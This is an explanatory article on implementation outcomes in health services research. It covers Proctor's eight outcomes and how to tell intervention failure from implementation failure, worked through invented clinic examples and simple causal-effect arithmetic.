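# Implementation outcomes: telling a method that fails from a method that goes unused

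## What is an implementation outcome, and why is it kept apart from effectiveness?

Implementation outcomes are measures of what happens to a method when people try to use it, such as whether a clinic's staff accept a new treatment, start using it, follow its instructions, can pay for it and still offer it some years later. The term comes from implementation science, the study of how research findings get into everyday practice, mostly in health care. It is common for a treatment to do well in trials but leave patients no better off a year after a health service introduces it in ordinary clinics. Implementation outcomes are needed because the patients' results alone don't show whether the treatment didn't work for those patients in those clinics or the clinics hardly gave it to anyone.

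The same question arises when an AI safety method scores well on a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) but changes nothing in practice. The method may fail outside the benchmark, or developers may have left it out, switched it off or set it up wrongly.

Suppose a regional health service wants its clinics to offer eight weekly sessions of talking therapy for depression, which therapists deliver from a manual. The therapy is the *intervention*, the thing someone is trying to put into use. To get therapists to use it, the service runs a two-day training course, pays for monthly supervision and adds a reminder to the patient record. These steps are *implementation strategies*. An intervention can succeed or fail separately from the strategies used to implement it, though people easily confuse the two in conversation. Excellent training can get therapists to adopt a useless therapy, and a good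 therapy can go unused because the training was poor.

*Efficacy* usually means a programme's effect under ideal conditions of implementation, and *effectiveness* means its effect under real-world conditions (Pinto, Canário and colleagues, 2023, *Implementation of Parenting Programs in Real-World Community Settings*). In an efficacy trial, the researchers might pick the therapists, supervise them every week and telephone patients who miss a session, so delivery stays close to its best. In ordinary clinics, delivery varies. The effect measured in an effectiveness study therefore depends on both how much the therapy helps a patient who gets it and how much of it the patients got.

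Published studies often leave out implementation data. Pinto and colleagues cite a review of workplace health programmes in which only 12.5% of the studies reported any. They also cite a review of 56 evaluations of psychological interventions, in which the evaluations reported on average 36% of the information that implementation scientists recommend.

### Three layers of outcome

In 2009, the social work researcher Enola Proctor and her colleagues published a model that sorts results into three layers. They built on it in *Outcomes for implementation research* (2011), which introduced the field's list of eight implementation outcomes.

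Implementation outcomes are the first layer. For the depression therapy, they would include the share of trained therapists who offer it and how much of the manual's content they use in their sessions.

The second layer, *service outcomes*, concerns the quality of care. Proctor and colleagues took it from the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body that had set six aims for health care, which were to be safe, effective, patient-centred, timely, efficient and equitable. Service outcomes have improved if, for example, patients with depression now start therapy within three weeks instead of four months, and patients in poor districts start as soon as those in rich ones.

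*Client outcomes* come last. Here they are the patients' symptoms and their ability to work and to look after their families.

A service can do well in one layer and badly in the next. Therapists may adopt the therapy and follow the manual closely while the waiting list grows, because eight sessions per patient take up many appointments. Or patients may start promptly and attend every session but feel no better. The layers overlap somewhat, because "effective" is itself one of the six service aims. In the client layer, treatment researchers look for improvement in individual patients, while implementation researchers look for it across the whole population a service looks after, which presumably includes people the therapy never reached.

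In the model, implementation outcomes come before the other two layers and affect them. Proctor and colleagues proposed this order as an aid to thinking and acknowledged that the links had barely been tested. For example, they hypothesized that a treatment helps clients more when it is used more widely within a service.

Proctor and colleagues define an implementation outcome as an effect of "deliberate and purposive actions" to bring a new treatment, practice or service into use. Their eight outcomes are acceptability, adoption, appropriateness, feasibility, fidelity, implementation cost, penetration and sustainability. The word "deliberate" excludes unplanned spread. If therapists had picked up the depression therapy from friends, with nobody trying to spread it, a count of its users would still be informative, but it would not strictly be an implementation outcome.

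Proctor and colleagues gave these outcomes three functions. The outcomes indicate whether implementation succeeded. They also serve as early signs of progress. For example, if only a fifth of the trained therapists have offered the therapy after three months, managers can act long before a change in symptoms could show. Finally, they are intermediate steps toward service and client outcomes. Proctor and colleagues call them necessary preconditions, since a treatment will not be effective if nobody implements it well.

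That last claim is true of some of the eight outcomes but doubtful for others. A therapy that no patient receives cannot help anyone. But an expensive therapy that therapists dislike may still help the patients who get it, at least while funding lasts. Proctor and colleagues describe a similar case, a highly effective treatment that is expensive, only mildly accepted and unlikely to last. They compare it with a moderately effective treatment that is cheap, welcome and widely delivered. To start a debate, they suggest that researchers model implementation success as a combination of a treatment's effectiveness and its implementation outcomes.

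This proposal is slightly odd right after an argument for keeping implementation outcomes apart from effectiveness, because it puts effectiveness back into the meaning of "success". It makes sense if measuring and deciding are treated as separate steps. A health service choosing between the two treatments needs both kinds of information, and it can weigh them only if somebody has measured each on its own.

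### Two ways to fail

The separation is mainly useful for explaining disappointing results. Proctor and colleagues speak of *intervention failure* when the intervention was ineffective in its new setting, and of *implementation failure* when people deployed a good intervention incorrectly. In the depression example, intervention failure would mean that therapists gave the full eight sessions as the manual describes and patients stayed as depressed as before. Implementation failure would mean that patients got two sessions of something loosely related to the therapy, or no sessions at all. The service should look for another therapy after an intervention failure, but should examine its training, staffing and scheduling after an implementation failure. Both failures can happen at once, when clinics deliver an ineffective therapy incorrectly.

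The distinction is older than the term "implementation outcome". In an essay reprinted in *Readings in Evaluation Research*, the American sociologist Edward Suchman (1969) argued that an evaluation should find out why a programme was or was not effective, as well as whether it was. He described a programme as a chain in which an activity influences a causal process, and that process produces the desired effect. If the activity does not influence the process, the result is *programme failure*. If it does but the desired effect still does not follow, the result is *theory failure*, because the theory linking the process to the effect was wrong. His example was an obesity clinic. An evaluator can find out whether attendance leads to weight loss, but Suchman considered whether weight loss makes heart disease less common to be a question for basic medical research.

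Suchman's pair divides the cases differently from the 2011 pair, as the obesity clinic shows if its final aim is less heart disease. Later readers might easily confuse the two pairs.

| What happened at the clinic | Term of 1969 | Term of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Few patients came, or staff ignored the plan, and nobody lost weight | Programme failure | Implementation failure |
| Patients came and staff followed the plan, and nobody lost weight | Programme failure | Intervention failure |
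| Patients lost weight, and heart disease stayed as common as before | Theory failure | Intervention failure |

Suchman's terms and the later ones differ in the middle row. Suchman's "programme failure" covers both a clinic that barely ran and a clinic that ran exactly as planned with a useless diet. The later terms separate these two cases, which is the distinction that matters to someone deciding whether to keep the diet.

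Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976), in *Evaluation Research*, raised an objection to Suchman's scheme that also bears on the newer one. They argued that when a programme does not influence the causal process, this is not only a programme failure but also a reason to question the theory behind the programme. The objection has some merit, because if no ordinary therapist can follow a manual, the fault may lie in the manual. A designer who calls every such case "implementation failure" will never have to revise anything.

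But one of their own cases shows the opposite danger. A county in Florida set up a programme to coordinate services for patients coming home from state mental hospitals, and evaluators compared it with a similar county that had no coordinator. In the county with the programme, 71.9% of patients received services from community agencies, against 91.7% in the other. Only 36.3% had their first contact within a month of leaving hospital, against 81.3%, and more went back to hospital, 46.9% against 38.5%. Chatterjee and colleagues took the study to support theories on which mental illness calls for changes in the structure of society. But they conceded that the coordination policy had perhaps not been put into effect in a way that provided the necessary services. The figures make that concession hard to avoid, so the study is of little use as evidence for a theory of mental illness. It gives some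 reason to doubt this way of coordinating services, but it could not show whether coordinated care would have kept patients out of hospital, because patients in the county with the programme got less care than those in the other.

A *type III error*, as *Implementation of diabetes prevention programs into clinical practice and community settings* (2025) uses the term, occurs when evaluators consider a programme ineffective although it might have worked with proper implementation. The name follows two terms from statistics: a type I error is seeing an effect that is not there, and a type II error is missing one that is. Hasson (2010), in *Systematic evaluation of implementation fidelity of complex interventions*, instead applies the term to the failure to deliver the programme as planned, which then leads to the wrong verdict. Mitroff and Bonoma used "error of the third kind" to mean running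 the wrong experiment. The first sense is the most useful here, since poor delivery is an error of evaluation only if the evaluator overlooks it.

The standard illustration is an experiment with former prisoners in Chicago. *Assessing Treatment Implementation Amid the Slings and Arrows of Reality* (Rezmovic, 1984) describes how evaluators compared four programmes there between 1977 and 1979. Two used volunteer counsellors, a third employed ex-offenders as paraprofessionals, and the fourth offered only employment counselling and referrals. The evaluators found no significant differences, and they discovered a reason only when they went back over the records. The volunteers had no set schedule for meeting their clients, the agencies had no way to ensure that the meetings took place, and just 5% of the experimental group had worked with a counsellor for at least five hours a month. The evaluators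 could not have seen this as it happened because they did not have permission to observe or record the sessions.

Hasson reports a study by Dobson and Cook in which one ex-offender in twenty received the programme as described. The proportion and population match those in the earlier case, which suggests that the two are the same experiment, so it is safer to count them as one.

The 5% figure shows that the Chicago experiment hardly tested regular counselling, so the main result is not good evidence that regular counselling makes no difference. It is not evidence that counselling works either, because the four programmes might still have come out level if every client had seen a counsellor each week. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll et al., 2007) gives the general rule that an evaluator cannot properly assess what an intervention contributed to the results without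 first assessing how faithfully staff delivered it. The rule applies to good results too, since patients may improve for reasons that have nothing to do with the manual.

### Where the list of eight came from

Proctor and colleagues were concerned that researchers assessed implementation differently and used the same words for different things. Some inferred that implementation had gone well because patients improved, while others measured what therapists and doctors did. To agree on terms, Proctor and colleagues convened a working group of implementation researchers. A doctoral student searched medical, nursing and psychological databases for the names of possible outcomes and their synonyms, and looked through listings of funded research for more examples. The group read conceptual papers and the methods sections of studies, met repeatedly, and recorded and transcribed its discussions.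 It settled on definitions that stayed close to existing usage but distinguished more clearly between similar terms.

The paper by Proctor and colleagues was a narrative review, in which experienced readers interpreted a body of literature without pooling its results statistically. This method is suited to mapping how researchers discuss a subject, but it cannot establish that there are eight separate things to measure, and Proctor and colleagues did not claim that it could. They called their list a "working taxonomy", said it probably included only the more obvious outcomes, and advised researchers to merge any two that always occurred together. They drew more on mental health care than on other fields, though they also included studies of physical health, smoking and cancer. The list has remained in use, and twelve years later Pinto and colleagues chose it over its main rival, RE-AIM, as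 the framework for their review because it covers more, including acceptability.

Proctor and colleagues were least satisfied with measurement. They wrote that much of it was "home-grown" and that almost no work had examined whether the instruments were any good. The *reliability* of a measure is how consistently it gives the same answer when the thing it measures has not changed. Its *validity* is how far it measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a valid questionnaire on whether therapists find a treatment acceptable picks up their view of the treatment, not their liking for the person who trained them.

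## What are the eight implementation outcomes, and how do they differ?

The eight outcomes are easiest to tell apart in a single case. Suppose ten clinics introduce a questionnaire to notice depression earlier in adults with a long-term illness such as diabetes. (The case and all its numbers are invented.) The patient answers nine questions in the waiting room. The clinician then adds up the score, discusses it at the same visit and offers another appointment if the score is high.

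The intervention consists of the questionnaire and these steps. The clinics use three implementation strategies: a two-hour training session for their 100 clinicians, a reminder on the clinicians' screens, and a coordinator who visits every clinic during the first year. In that year, 8,000 patients are eligible.

### The definitions, in one example

Proctor's working group defined *acceptability* in 2011 as the perception among the people involved that an intervention is agreeable, palatable or satisfactory. After three months, 70 of the 100 clinicians agree that they like the questionnaire. Patients, managers and funders can also rate its acceptability, and may disagree with the clinicians. The working group wanted raters to know the intervention or to have used it. It also expected ratings to change with experience, so a rating from before the launch can't replace one from month six.

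*Appropriateness* is the perceived fit of an intervention with a setting, a provider or a patient, or with the problem it addresses. Here 85 clinicians consider the questionnaire suitable for patients with a long-term illness. The working group valued this outcome because it can reveal resistance from staff who feel that a new programme lies outside their job or their clinic's purpose. A diabetes nurse, for example, might think that asking about mood is a psychologist's job.

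*Feasibility* is the extent to which people can successfully carry out an intervention in a given setting. Two of the clinics have no private place for patients to write down their answers, and only 55 clinicians say they can deal with the score in a normal appointment.

*Adoption* is the intention or initial decision to use an intervention, or the first action taken to use it. Nine of the ten clinics decide to use the questionnaire, and 80 clinicians try it at least once.

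*Penetration* is how fully a practice is integrated into a service and its parts. Evaluators usually express it as a share. By the end of the year, 2,400 of the 8,000 eligible patients have filled in the questionnaire, so penetration is 30%.

*Fidelity* is the degree to which staff deliver the intervention as its protocol prescribes or as its developers intended. It has five dimensions:

- Adherence is whether staff follow the prescribed steps. The coordinator checks 200 records and finds that clinicians discussed the score at the same visit in 120 of them.
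- Exposure, or dose, is how much of the intervention people get. Some patients answer all nine questions, while others hear their name called after four.
- Quality of delivery is how well staff do it. A clinician can talk through a high score with care, or read the number aloud and move on to blood sugar.
- Component differentiation concerns the parts that set the intervention apart from usual care. If a clinician asks "How is your mood?" and fills in the form from the reply, the patient has received usual care with extra paperwork.
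- Participant responsiveness is how far patients take part. A patient who ticks "not at all" nine times without reading has technically completed the questionnaire.

The dimensions of fidelity can differ widely within one project. *mHealth Intervention to Promote Nonexercise Physical Activity* (Aittasalo, Tokola and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Finnish trial of an activity meter, a phone app and counselling for people with type 2 diabetes. Physiotherapists held 112 of the 117 planned face-to-face sessions, but average weekly use of the activity meter was 54%, and it ranged from 80% down to 17% during the six months. A single fidelity score would have obscured the difference between staff adherence and patients' exposure to the device.

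*Implementation cost* is the cost of putting an intervention into use. It combines the costs of the intervention, the strategy and the setting. In the example, the clinicians' time for the questionnaire costs £3 per patient, or £7,200 for the 2,400 patients who fill it in. The training and the coordinator cost £33,000. Two clinics also spend £3,000 between them on private corners in their waiting rooms, which the other clinics already had. The total is £43,200, or £18 per patient, so a manager who budgets for the questionnaire alone will have only a sixth of the money needed. If twice as many patients had filled it in, the cost per patient would have fallen to £10.50, because the training, the coordinator and the private corners would have cost the same.

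*Sustainability* is the extent to which a service maintains a new intervention within its ongoing, stable operations. In the example, the coordinator leaves after twelve months, and a year later six of the nine clinics that adopted the questionnaire still use it. The working group drew on an earlier account in which a practice becomes established in an organisation in three stages. It first passes a single hurdle, such as a move from temporary to permanent funding, then recurs in routines such as the annual budget, and finally spreads to every part of the organisation. This last stage is hard to distinguish from penetration, and researchers have used the same term, "niche saturation", for both.

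The working group also set out who or what each outcome describes, when it matters most and where the data usually come from:

| Outcome | Level of analysis | Stage at which it matters most | Usual sources of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Individual provider or patient | Early for adoption, ongoing for penetration, late for sustainability | Surveys, interviews, administrative data such as refusals |
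| Adoption | Individual provider, organisation | Early to middle | Administrative data, observation, interviews, surveys |
| Appropriateness | Individual provider or patient, organisation | Early, before adoption | Surveys, interviews, focus groups |
| Feasibility | Individual provider, organisation | Early, during adoption | Surveys, administrative data |
| Fidelity | Individual provider | Early to middle | Observation, checklists, self-report |
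| Implementation cost | Provider or institution | Early for adoption and feasibility, middle for penetration, late for sustainability | Administrative data |
| Penetration | Organisation | Middle to late | Case audits, checklists |
| Sustainability | Administrators, organisation | Late | Case audits, interviews, questionnaires, checklists |

The stages were the group's expectations. Proctor, Bunger and colleagues (2023), in *Ten years of implementation outcomes research*, reviewed 400 papers that cited the 2011 article and measured at least one outcome. The late phase, in which a service tries to keep an intervention going, was studied in 11% of all the papers but in 44% of those on sustainability. These figures show when researchers chose to measure an outcome, but not whether it matters most at that stage. The researchers had also all cited the 2011 article, which gave the expected stages,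 so it may have influenced their choices.

### Liking, fit and practicality

Acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility cause the most confusion. The working group found researchers using the three words interchangeably, and itself listed "practicability" as a synonym for both appropriateness and feasibility.

Weiner, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Psychometric assessment of three newly developed implementation outcome measures*, treat acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility as judgements that something matches a criterion, and distinguish them by the criterion used. The criterion for acceptability is personal, so two clinicians with different needs and preferences can reach different verdicts on the same questionnaire without either being mistaken. For appropriateness, the criterion is technical or social, such as whether the questionnaire works for its purpose with these patients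 or whether it agrees with the clinic's norms and mission. For feasibility, it is practical, and depends on whether staff can do the task fairly easily with the time, money and other resources they have.

A method can meet some of these criteria and fail others. A clinician may consider the questionnaire the right tool for detecting depression but hate reading out fixed questions to someone in tears, which makes it appropriate but unacceptable. She may also like the questionnaire although many of her patients have dementia and can't report their mood over the past two weeks, which makes it acceptable but inappropriate. And a clinic may regard detecting depression as central to its work but have nobody to see the patients with high scores, which makes the questionnaire appropriate but infeasible.

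A single cause can lower two ratings. Weiner and colleagues give the example of a practice that managers make compulsory. A therapist may find it unacceptable because it reduces her autonomy, and inappropriate because it conflicts with her organisation's philosophy of treatment. Standardisation can also make a practice seem inappropriate for patients with varied needs and infeasible with the present staff. But they expected some causes to affect mainly one rating. Being able to try a practice and then drop it would mainly affect acceptability, relevance to patients' needs would affect appropriateness, and a shortage of time or money would affect feasibility.

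The 2011 definition of appropriateness refers to *perceived* fit, but the definition of feasibility refers to whether people *can* carry out the intervention. A clinician can therefore be wrong about whether an intervention is feasible, but not about whether she likes it. If 45 clinicians report that the score takes too long to discuss, but the discussion takes three minutes when timed, the survey has measured an opinion about feasibility. That opinion still matters because it may be why they don't use the questionnaire, but the remedy isn't a longer appointment.

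In practice, people do not separate the three outcomes so neatly. *Blurring the lines* (Fehlberg, Stark and colleagues, 2024) studied genetics clinicians in an Australian programme that sequenced the genomes of critically ill infants and children. Some months after the diagnostic result, the programme offered families additional findings, such as whether a parent carried a gene for a treatable heart condition. The researchers surveyed 53 clinicians before this service began and 40 afterwards, and then interviewed 14. Ratings on the three outcomes tended to rise and fall together. In the interviews, the researcher read out each outcome's definition and asked about it separately, but the clinicians' answers still combined two or three of them, and one clinician remarked that "there's a Venn diagram". Some, for instance, found the service less acceptable because it would take time from existing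 patients.

The interview may have encouraged some of this mixing, because the question on acceptability came last, after those on feasibility and appropriateness, and began "With this in mind". Two reasons can also be connected but distinct. For example, people can dislike a method because they lack the time for it.

In interviews by Fehlberg and colleagues, additional findings could be acceptable to clinicians and appropriate to their role but less feasible, because the service did not regard them as core business and resources were short. This pattern is a case against their suggestion that acceptability might one day stand in for appropriateness and feasibility, since a manager with only an acceptability score would have missed the problem.

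Aittasalo and colleagues had the same difficulty while planning their trial. They had divided acceptability into usefulness, ease of use, credibility and satisfaction, and found that these overlapped considerably with others' definitions of adoption, appropriateness and feasibility. They reported only fidelity and acceptability, so the results on whether the activity meter was feasible for patients appear under ease of use, as part of acceptability.

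### Adoption against penetration

Adoption concerns a decision or a first try, and penetration concerns how far the practice then extends. The working group gave two ratios for penetration, one for patients and one for providers. In the invented clinics, where each clinician sees 80 eligible patients a year, the figures come out very differently:

| Measure | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption by clinics | Clinics that decided to use it ÷ clinics invited | 9 of 10, or 90% |
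| Adoption by clinicians | Clinicians who tried it at least once ÷ clinicians trained | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Penetration among providers | Clinicians who deliver it regularly ÷ clinicians trained | 50 of 100, or 50% |
| Penetration among patients | Patients who filled it in ÷ patients eligible | 2,400 of 8,000, or 30% |

A clinician who tries the questionnaire on one patient counts as much towards adoption as one who gives it to all 80 patients. So nine out of ten clinics can "have adopted" the questionnaire even if most patients never see it.

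The patient ratio also depends on the patients, who can refuse. Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptualizing outcomes for use with the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR)*, classify the provider ratio as an implementation outcome but place the patient ratio among the innovation's effects on the people who receive, deliver or decide on it.

Researchers can split the patient ratio into a part that depends on staff and a part that depends on patients. According to *Use of implementation mapping*, the BeatPain trial, which tested drug-free pain treatment at community health centres in Utah, measured both the percentage of potentially eligible patients whom staff asked about the programme and the percentage of those asked who agreed to take part. If the clinicians in the invented example asked 3,000 of the 8,000 eligible patients (37.5%) and 2,400 of those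 agreed (80%), the product is again 30%. Most patients who were asked agreed, so the ratio is low mainly because clinicians didn't ask most of the eligible patients.

BeatPain's labels, however, differ from the 2011 usage. Its researchers called the share of patients asked "adoption", although it is closer to penetration. They called the share who agreed "acceptability", but a patient may like the sound of a programme and still decline it for lack of time. Acceptability measured by agreement also can't explain why people agreed.

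Many researchers prefer the word *reach* for the patient ratio. *Scaling up the Med-South Lifestyle Program in public health settings* uses adoption for sites and reach for individuals, which is a simple way to distinguish them. But it defines reach as the number and characteristics of the people referred, enrolled and retained. Without the number of eligible people, this count can't show whether a programme reached most of them or very few.

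Others treat penetration and reach as separate outcomes. *Practical application of hybrid effectiveness–implementation studies for intervention research* (Handley, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) lists both, and uses penetration for questions such as how well staff have fitted an intervention into their workflow. The confusion dates from 2011, when the working group defined penetration as integration but calculated it as coverage. A clinic can have one without the other. For example, a temporary nurse who does nothing else might deliver the intervention to every eligible patient while the regular staff's routines stay the same. Reporting the numerator and the denominator avoids the confusion, whichever term is used.

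### The referent of a rating

Several of the eight outcomes can describe the intervention, the strategy that introduces it, or a wider effort to introduce several interventions at once. A rating's *referent* is the thing it describes, and the working group asked researchers to report the referent for every outcome.

Suppose that clinicians in the invented example rate "the depression programme" at 2.1 out of 5 for acceptability. If they were rating the questionnaire, the clinics should perhaps look for a better one. If they were rating the reminder, which covers half the screen at every visit, the clinics can switch it off and keep the questionnaire. If the clinics introduced four other mental health measures that year, the clinicians may just be tired of new measures. The score is nearly useless until someone finds out what the clinicians were reacting to.

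Published studies differ in what they measure the acceptability of. Handley and colleagues' examples include a South African trial of Khanya, in which peers helped people with HIV to take their medicines and cut down on alcohol and drugs. Its researchers assessed the acceptability of the intervention itself. In another trial, of music with movement for people with dementia and their carers, the researchers assessed the acceptability of the strategies that promoted the intervention. Averaging the two results would combine opinions of an intervention with opinions of strategies for promoting one.

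Weiner and colleagues wrote questionnaire items such as "This EBP seems suitable" (EBP stands for evidence-based practice). They left out the purpose, the patients and the setting to keep their first test of the wording general, so anyone who uses such an item has to add what is suitable, for whom and where.

### Opinions and behaviour, forecasts and results

Proctor and colleagues report in their ten-year review that Lyon and Bruns later distinguished *perceptual* outcomes (acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility) from *behavioural* ones (adoption, fidelity and penetration). Implementation cost and sustainability are in neither group.

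The division is useful because a service can do well on one side only. For example, 85 clinicians might consider the questionnaire suitable while only 30% of patients get it. Published studies have examined opinions more often than use. Of the 400 papers, 52% examined acceptability and 16% examined penetration. Proctor and colleagues concluded that researchers know more about which interventions people like than about how far those interventions reach and benefit communities.

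Adoption doesn't fit the division perfectly. *Implementation capital* lists it among the perceptions, with acceptability and appropriateness. The 2011 definition covers both intention and action, so it allows either reading. A clinician who plans to start using the questionnaire next month has adopted it in one sense, even though no patient has seen it yet. It is safer to report intentions and first uses as separate figures.

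The other refinement distinguishes *anticipated* outcomes, which have not happened yet, from *actual* outcomes, which have. It comes from the addendum by Damschroder and colleagues to the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR), a widely used list of conditions that help or hinder implementation, such as the features of an organisation. *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback* covers only those conditions and leaves outcomes to the addendum. The conditions are used to predict anticipated outcomes and to explain actual ones.

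Damschroder and colleagues use different words for each kind. *Adoptability* is the likelihood that people will decide to use an intervention, and *adoption* is the extent to which they do. *Implementability* and *implementation* make the same distinction for putting the intervention in place and delivering it, as do *sustainability* and *sustainment* for keeping it going. If 90 of the 100 clinicians intend before the launch to use the questionnaire, and 80 have used it by the end of the year, the 90 is a measure of adoptability and the 80 a measure of adoption. If evaluators call both figures "adoption", it will look as if ten clinicians stopped using the questionnaire, when in fact they never started.

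This distinction is separate from the one between opinion and behaviour. Damschroder and colleagues allow actual outcomes to be based on perceptions as well as measurements, so a manager's impression that her clinic now uses the questionnaire routinely is an opinion about an actual outcome. They also remove acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility from the outcomes and call them *antecedent assessments*, because these three can predict use.

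The addendum's use of "sustainability" for long-term prospects differs from common usage. *Re-conceptualizing implementation outcomes of health innovations as modes or attributes* (Balayah, Stavropoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 publications that defined what it means to sustain an innovation. In 14 of them, "sustainability" meant that delivery had continued. In the other two, one of which was the addendum, it meant only the capacity or likelihood of continuing. A claim that a programme "has high sustainability" may therefore mean that it has been used for several years or that someone hopes it will last.

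### Proposed additions

The working group expected its list to grow. In the ten-year review, 32 of the 400 papers examined outcomes outside the original eight, under 24 names. The most common were usefulness, usability and utility, in 14 papers. Others were evidence of delivery, patients' responsiveness, timely initiation, scale-up, features of the clinician such as competence, and features of the intervention such as adaptability.

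Proctor and colleagues replied that many of these terms were old outcomes under new names. "Use", "provision" and "evidence of delivery" could be adoption or penetration, and "engagement" and "participant responsiveness" were close to acceptability. They saw other candidates, such as clinicians' skill, as possible causes of implementation outcomes. In the invented clinics, a clinician's ease in talking about depression may affect whether she uses the questionnaire, but it is a result of introducing the questionnaire only if the training course produced it.

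The reply is convincing for "use" and "provision", but less so for participant responsiveness, which the 2011 article had listed as a dimension of fidelity. A patient can answer all nine questions attentively and dislike every one of them. The originators of the list have placed the same term under two different outcomes, which makes other researchers' wish for a separate name understandable.

Proctor and colleagues were more open to adding usefulness and scale-up. In 2011 the working group had treated usefulness as a synonym of appropriateness, and utility as a synonym of feasibility. By 2023 they thought these terms might describe a distinct outcome, because so many studies used them that way. They asked anyone proposing a new outcome to define it, test its measurement and explain how it differs from the existing eight.

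Scale-up doesn't yet pass the first of those tests. Balayah and colleagues collected 55 outcome labels from 53 publications and found that writers used "scale-up" and related terms in incompatible ways. In one publication it meant that a practice had become routine locally, while in others it meant expanding a tested practice to more people. The second meaning is close to penetration with a larger denominator. If the ten clinics belong to a region with 200, the share of eligible patients reached across the region gives much of the same information.

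Balayah and colleagues also propose *implementation pace*, the speed at which a service reaches its milestones, and *de-implementation*, the removal of an old practice. Pace looks more like a way of reporting the other outcomes than a new one, since it times adoption, training or spread. De-implementation covers something the eight leave out. Clinicians who hand out the new questionnaire but still ask the two questions about mood that it was supposed to replace may score well on all eight outcomes while doing the work twice.

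Handley and colleagues add availability, scale-up and health equity to their list. Availability is the supply of an intervention at a given time. Measuring it helps distinguish a clinician who doesn't want to use the questionnaire from one whose clinic has run out of forms. Equity was already among the service outcomes in the 2011 model, but counting it as an implementation outcome too leads evaluators to break the other figures down by group. For example, the 30% penetration in the invented clinics could be an average of 45% among patients who speak the clinicians' language and 5% among those who don't.

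## How can a study tell a method that fails from one that goes unused?

Suppose that 10% of the people in a town catch a disease each year, and that a health service can offer residents one of two preventive methods. The first halves a person's risk, but only 30% of the people offered it use it. The second cuts the risk by 15%, and everyone uses it. Suppose also that users of the first method would otherwise have been as likely to catch the disease as anyone else.

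| Per 10,000 people offered the method | Strong method, little used | Weak method, fully used |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Users who fall ill | 150 (5%) | 850 (8.5%) |
| Non-users who fall ill | 700 (10%) | none, as there are no non-users |
| All who fall ill | 850 (8.5%) | 850 (8.5%) |

A researcher who counts only the sick gets 8.5% in both cases, and needs to measure use as well to tell them apart. The difference matters because the health service should try to get more people to use the first method, but look for something better than the second.

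### Dividing by the difference in use

A randomised trial that measures use can estimate how well the method works for the people who use it. Suppose researchers offer the strong method to 10,000 people chosen at random and don't offer it to another 10,000. In the first group, 8.5% fall ill, compared with 10% in the second. The difference of 1.5 percentage points is the effect of the *offer*. Researchers call this the *intention-to-treat* effect, because it compares everyone as assigned, whether or not they used the method.

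Some people would use the method with or without the offer, and others would refuse it either way. The offer changes nothing for them, so they add nothing to the difference between the groups. The whole 1.5 points must come from people who use the method because someone offered it to them. They make up 30% of the group, so the effect among them is:

1.5 points ÷ 0.30 = 5 points

This is the fall from 10% to 5% that the example assumed. For the weak method, the same calculation gives 1.5 ÷ 1.00 = 1.5 points. Statisticians call the result the *complier average causal effect*, which is the difference in outcome between the assigned groups divided by the difference in use between them. If 40% of the people with an offer had used the method, and 10% of those without one had bought it for themselves, the divisor would still be 0.30.

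The correction depends on several assumptions. The study must assign the offer at random, so that the two groups would otherwise have had about the same risk. The offer must not lead anyone to do the opposite of what it encourages, such as avoiding the method out of irritation at the person offering it. And one person's use must not change another person's risk, which is doubtful for an infectious disease.

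The assumption most likely to fail is that the offer affects health only through use. Suppose the nurse who offers the method also gives diet advice that lowers everyone's risk by half a point, whether or not they use the method. The difference between the groups grows to 2 points, and the correction gives 6.7 points instead of 5. Partial use can cause an error of the same size. If another 20% of the people offered the method use half of it and get half the benefit, but the researchers count them as non-users, their benefit is wrongly attributed to the full users.

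Errors in measuring use can also make a good method look weak. If 90% of people claim to use the strong method when only 30% do, the researchers will divide by 0.90, get 1.7 points, and conclude that the method is weak and that nearly everyone uses it.

Low use also makes the answer less certain. With 10,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the offer runs from about 0.7 to 2.3 points. Dividing both ends by 0.30 gives 2.3 to 7.7 points for the effect among users. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval for the offer runs from −1.0 to 4.0 points, and the interval for users from −3.5 to 13.5. The upper end is impossible, since a method can't remove more than the 10 points of starting risk. Dividing also can't make an inconclusive trial conclusive, because an interval that includes zero still includes zero afterwards. To detect a method's effect as reliably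 at 30% use as at full use, researchers need roughly eleven times as many participants, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the share of people who use the method.

At 1% use, even the trial with 20,000 people would give a corrected interval of more than 80 points in either direction. If nobody uses the method, the correction divides zero by zero and gives no estimate. The researchers then know that this offer, made in this way, helps nobody, but they can only guess from trials elsewhere what the method would do for people in that setting who used it.

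### Should effectiveness and use be added or multiplied?

Proctor's working group suggested modeling implementation success (I) as a function of a treatment's effectiveness (E) plus its implementation outcomes (IOs). The group described two situations under this model: in situation A, the treatment is highly effective but expensive, and in situation B, it is moderately effective but cheap and welcome.

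Taking the plus sign literally can rank methods wrongly. The strong method in the opening example cuts risk by 0.50 and reaches 0.30 of people, for a sum of 0.80. The weak method cuts risk by 0.15 and reaches everyone, for a sum of 1.15, so it ranks higher even though the two methods prevent the same number of illnesses. A method that halves the risk but reaches nobody would score 0.50, while one that removes a fifth of the risk and reaches a fifth of the people would score only 0.40.

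Multiplication avoids both errors. The strong method scores 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15, the weak one 0.15 × 1.00 = 0.15, and a method that nobody uses scores zero. The product is the share of all illness that the method prevents. UNC Gillings School's *Implementation Science* describes a similar "formula for success" from a 2005 synthesis led by Dean Fixsen, in which better outcomes require all three factors. A training aid by Moore, in *Implementation Equation*, explicitly multiplies four components (an evidence-based practice, strategies for change, an enabling context and good implementation), because a zero in any of them blocks the result.

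Multiplying all eight implementation outcomes would be a mistake, however. Staff may detest a compulsory procedure and carry it out anyway, so zero acceptability need not mean zero benefit. If staff dislike a method, fewer of them adopt it and fewer patients get it, so multiplying acceptability, adoption and penetration would count the same problem three times. Fidelity is also hard to use as a multiplier, because half the sessions of a therapy may give half the benefit, nearly all of it, or none.

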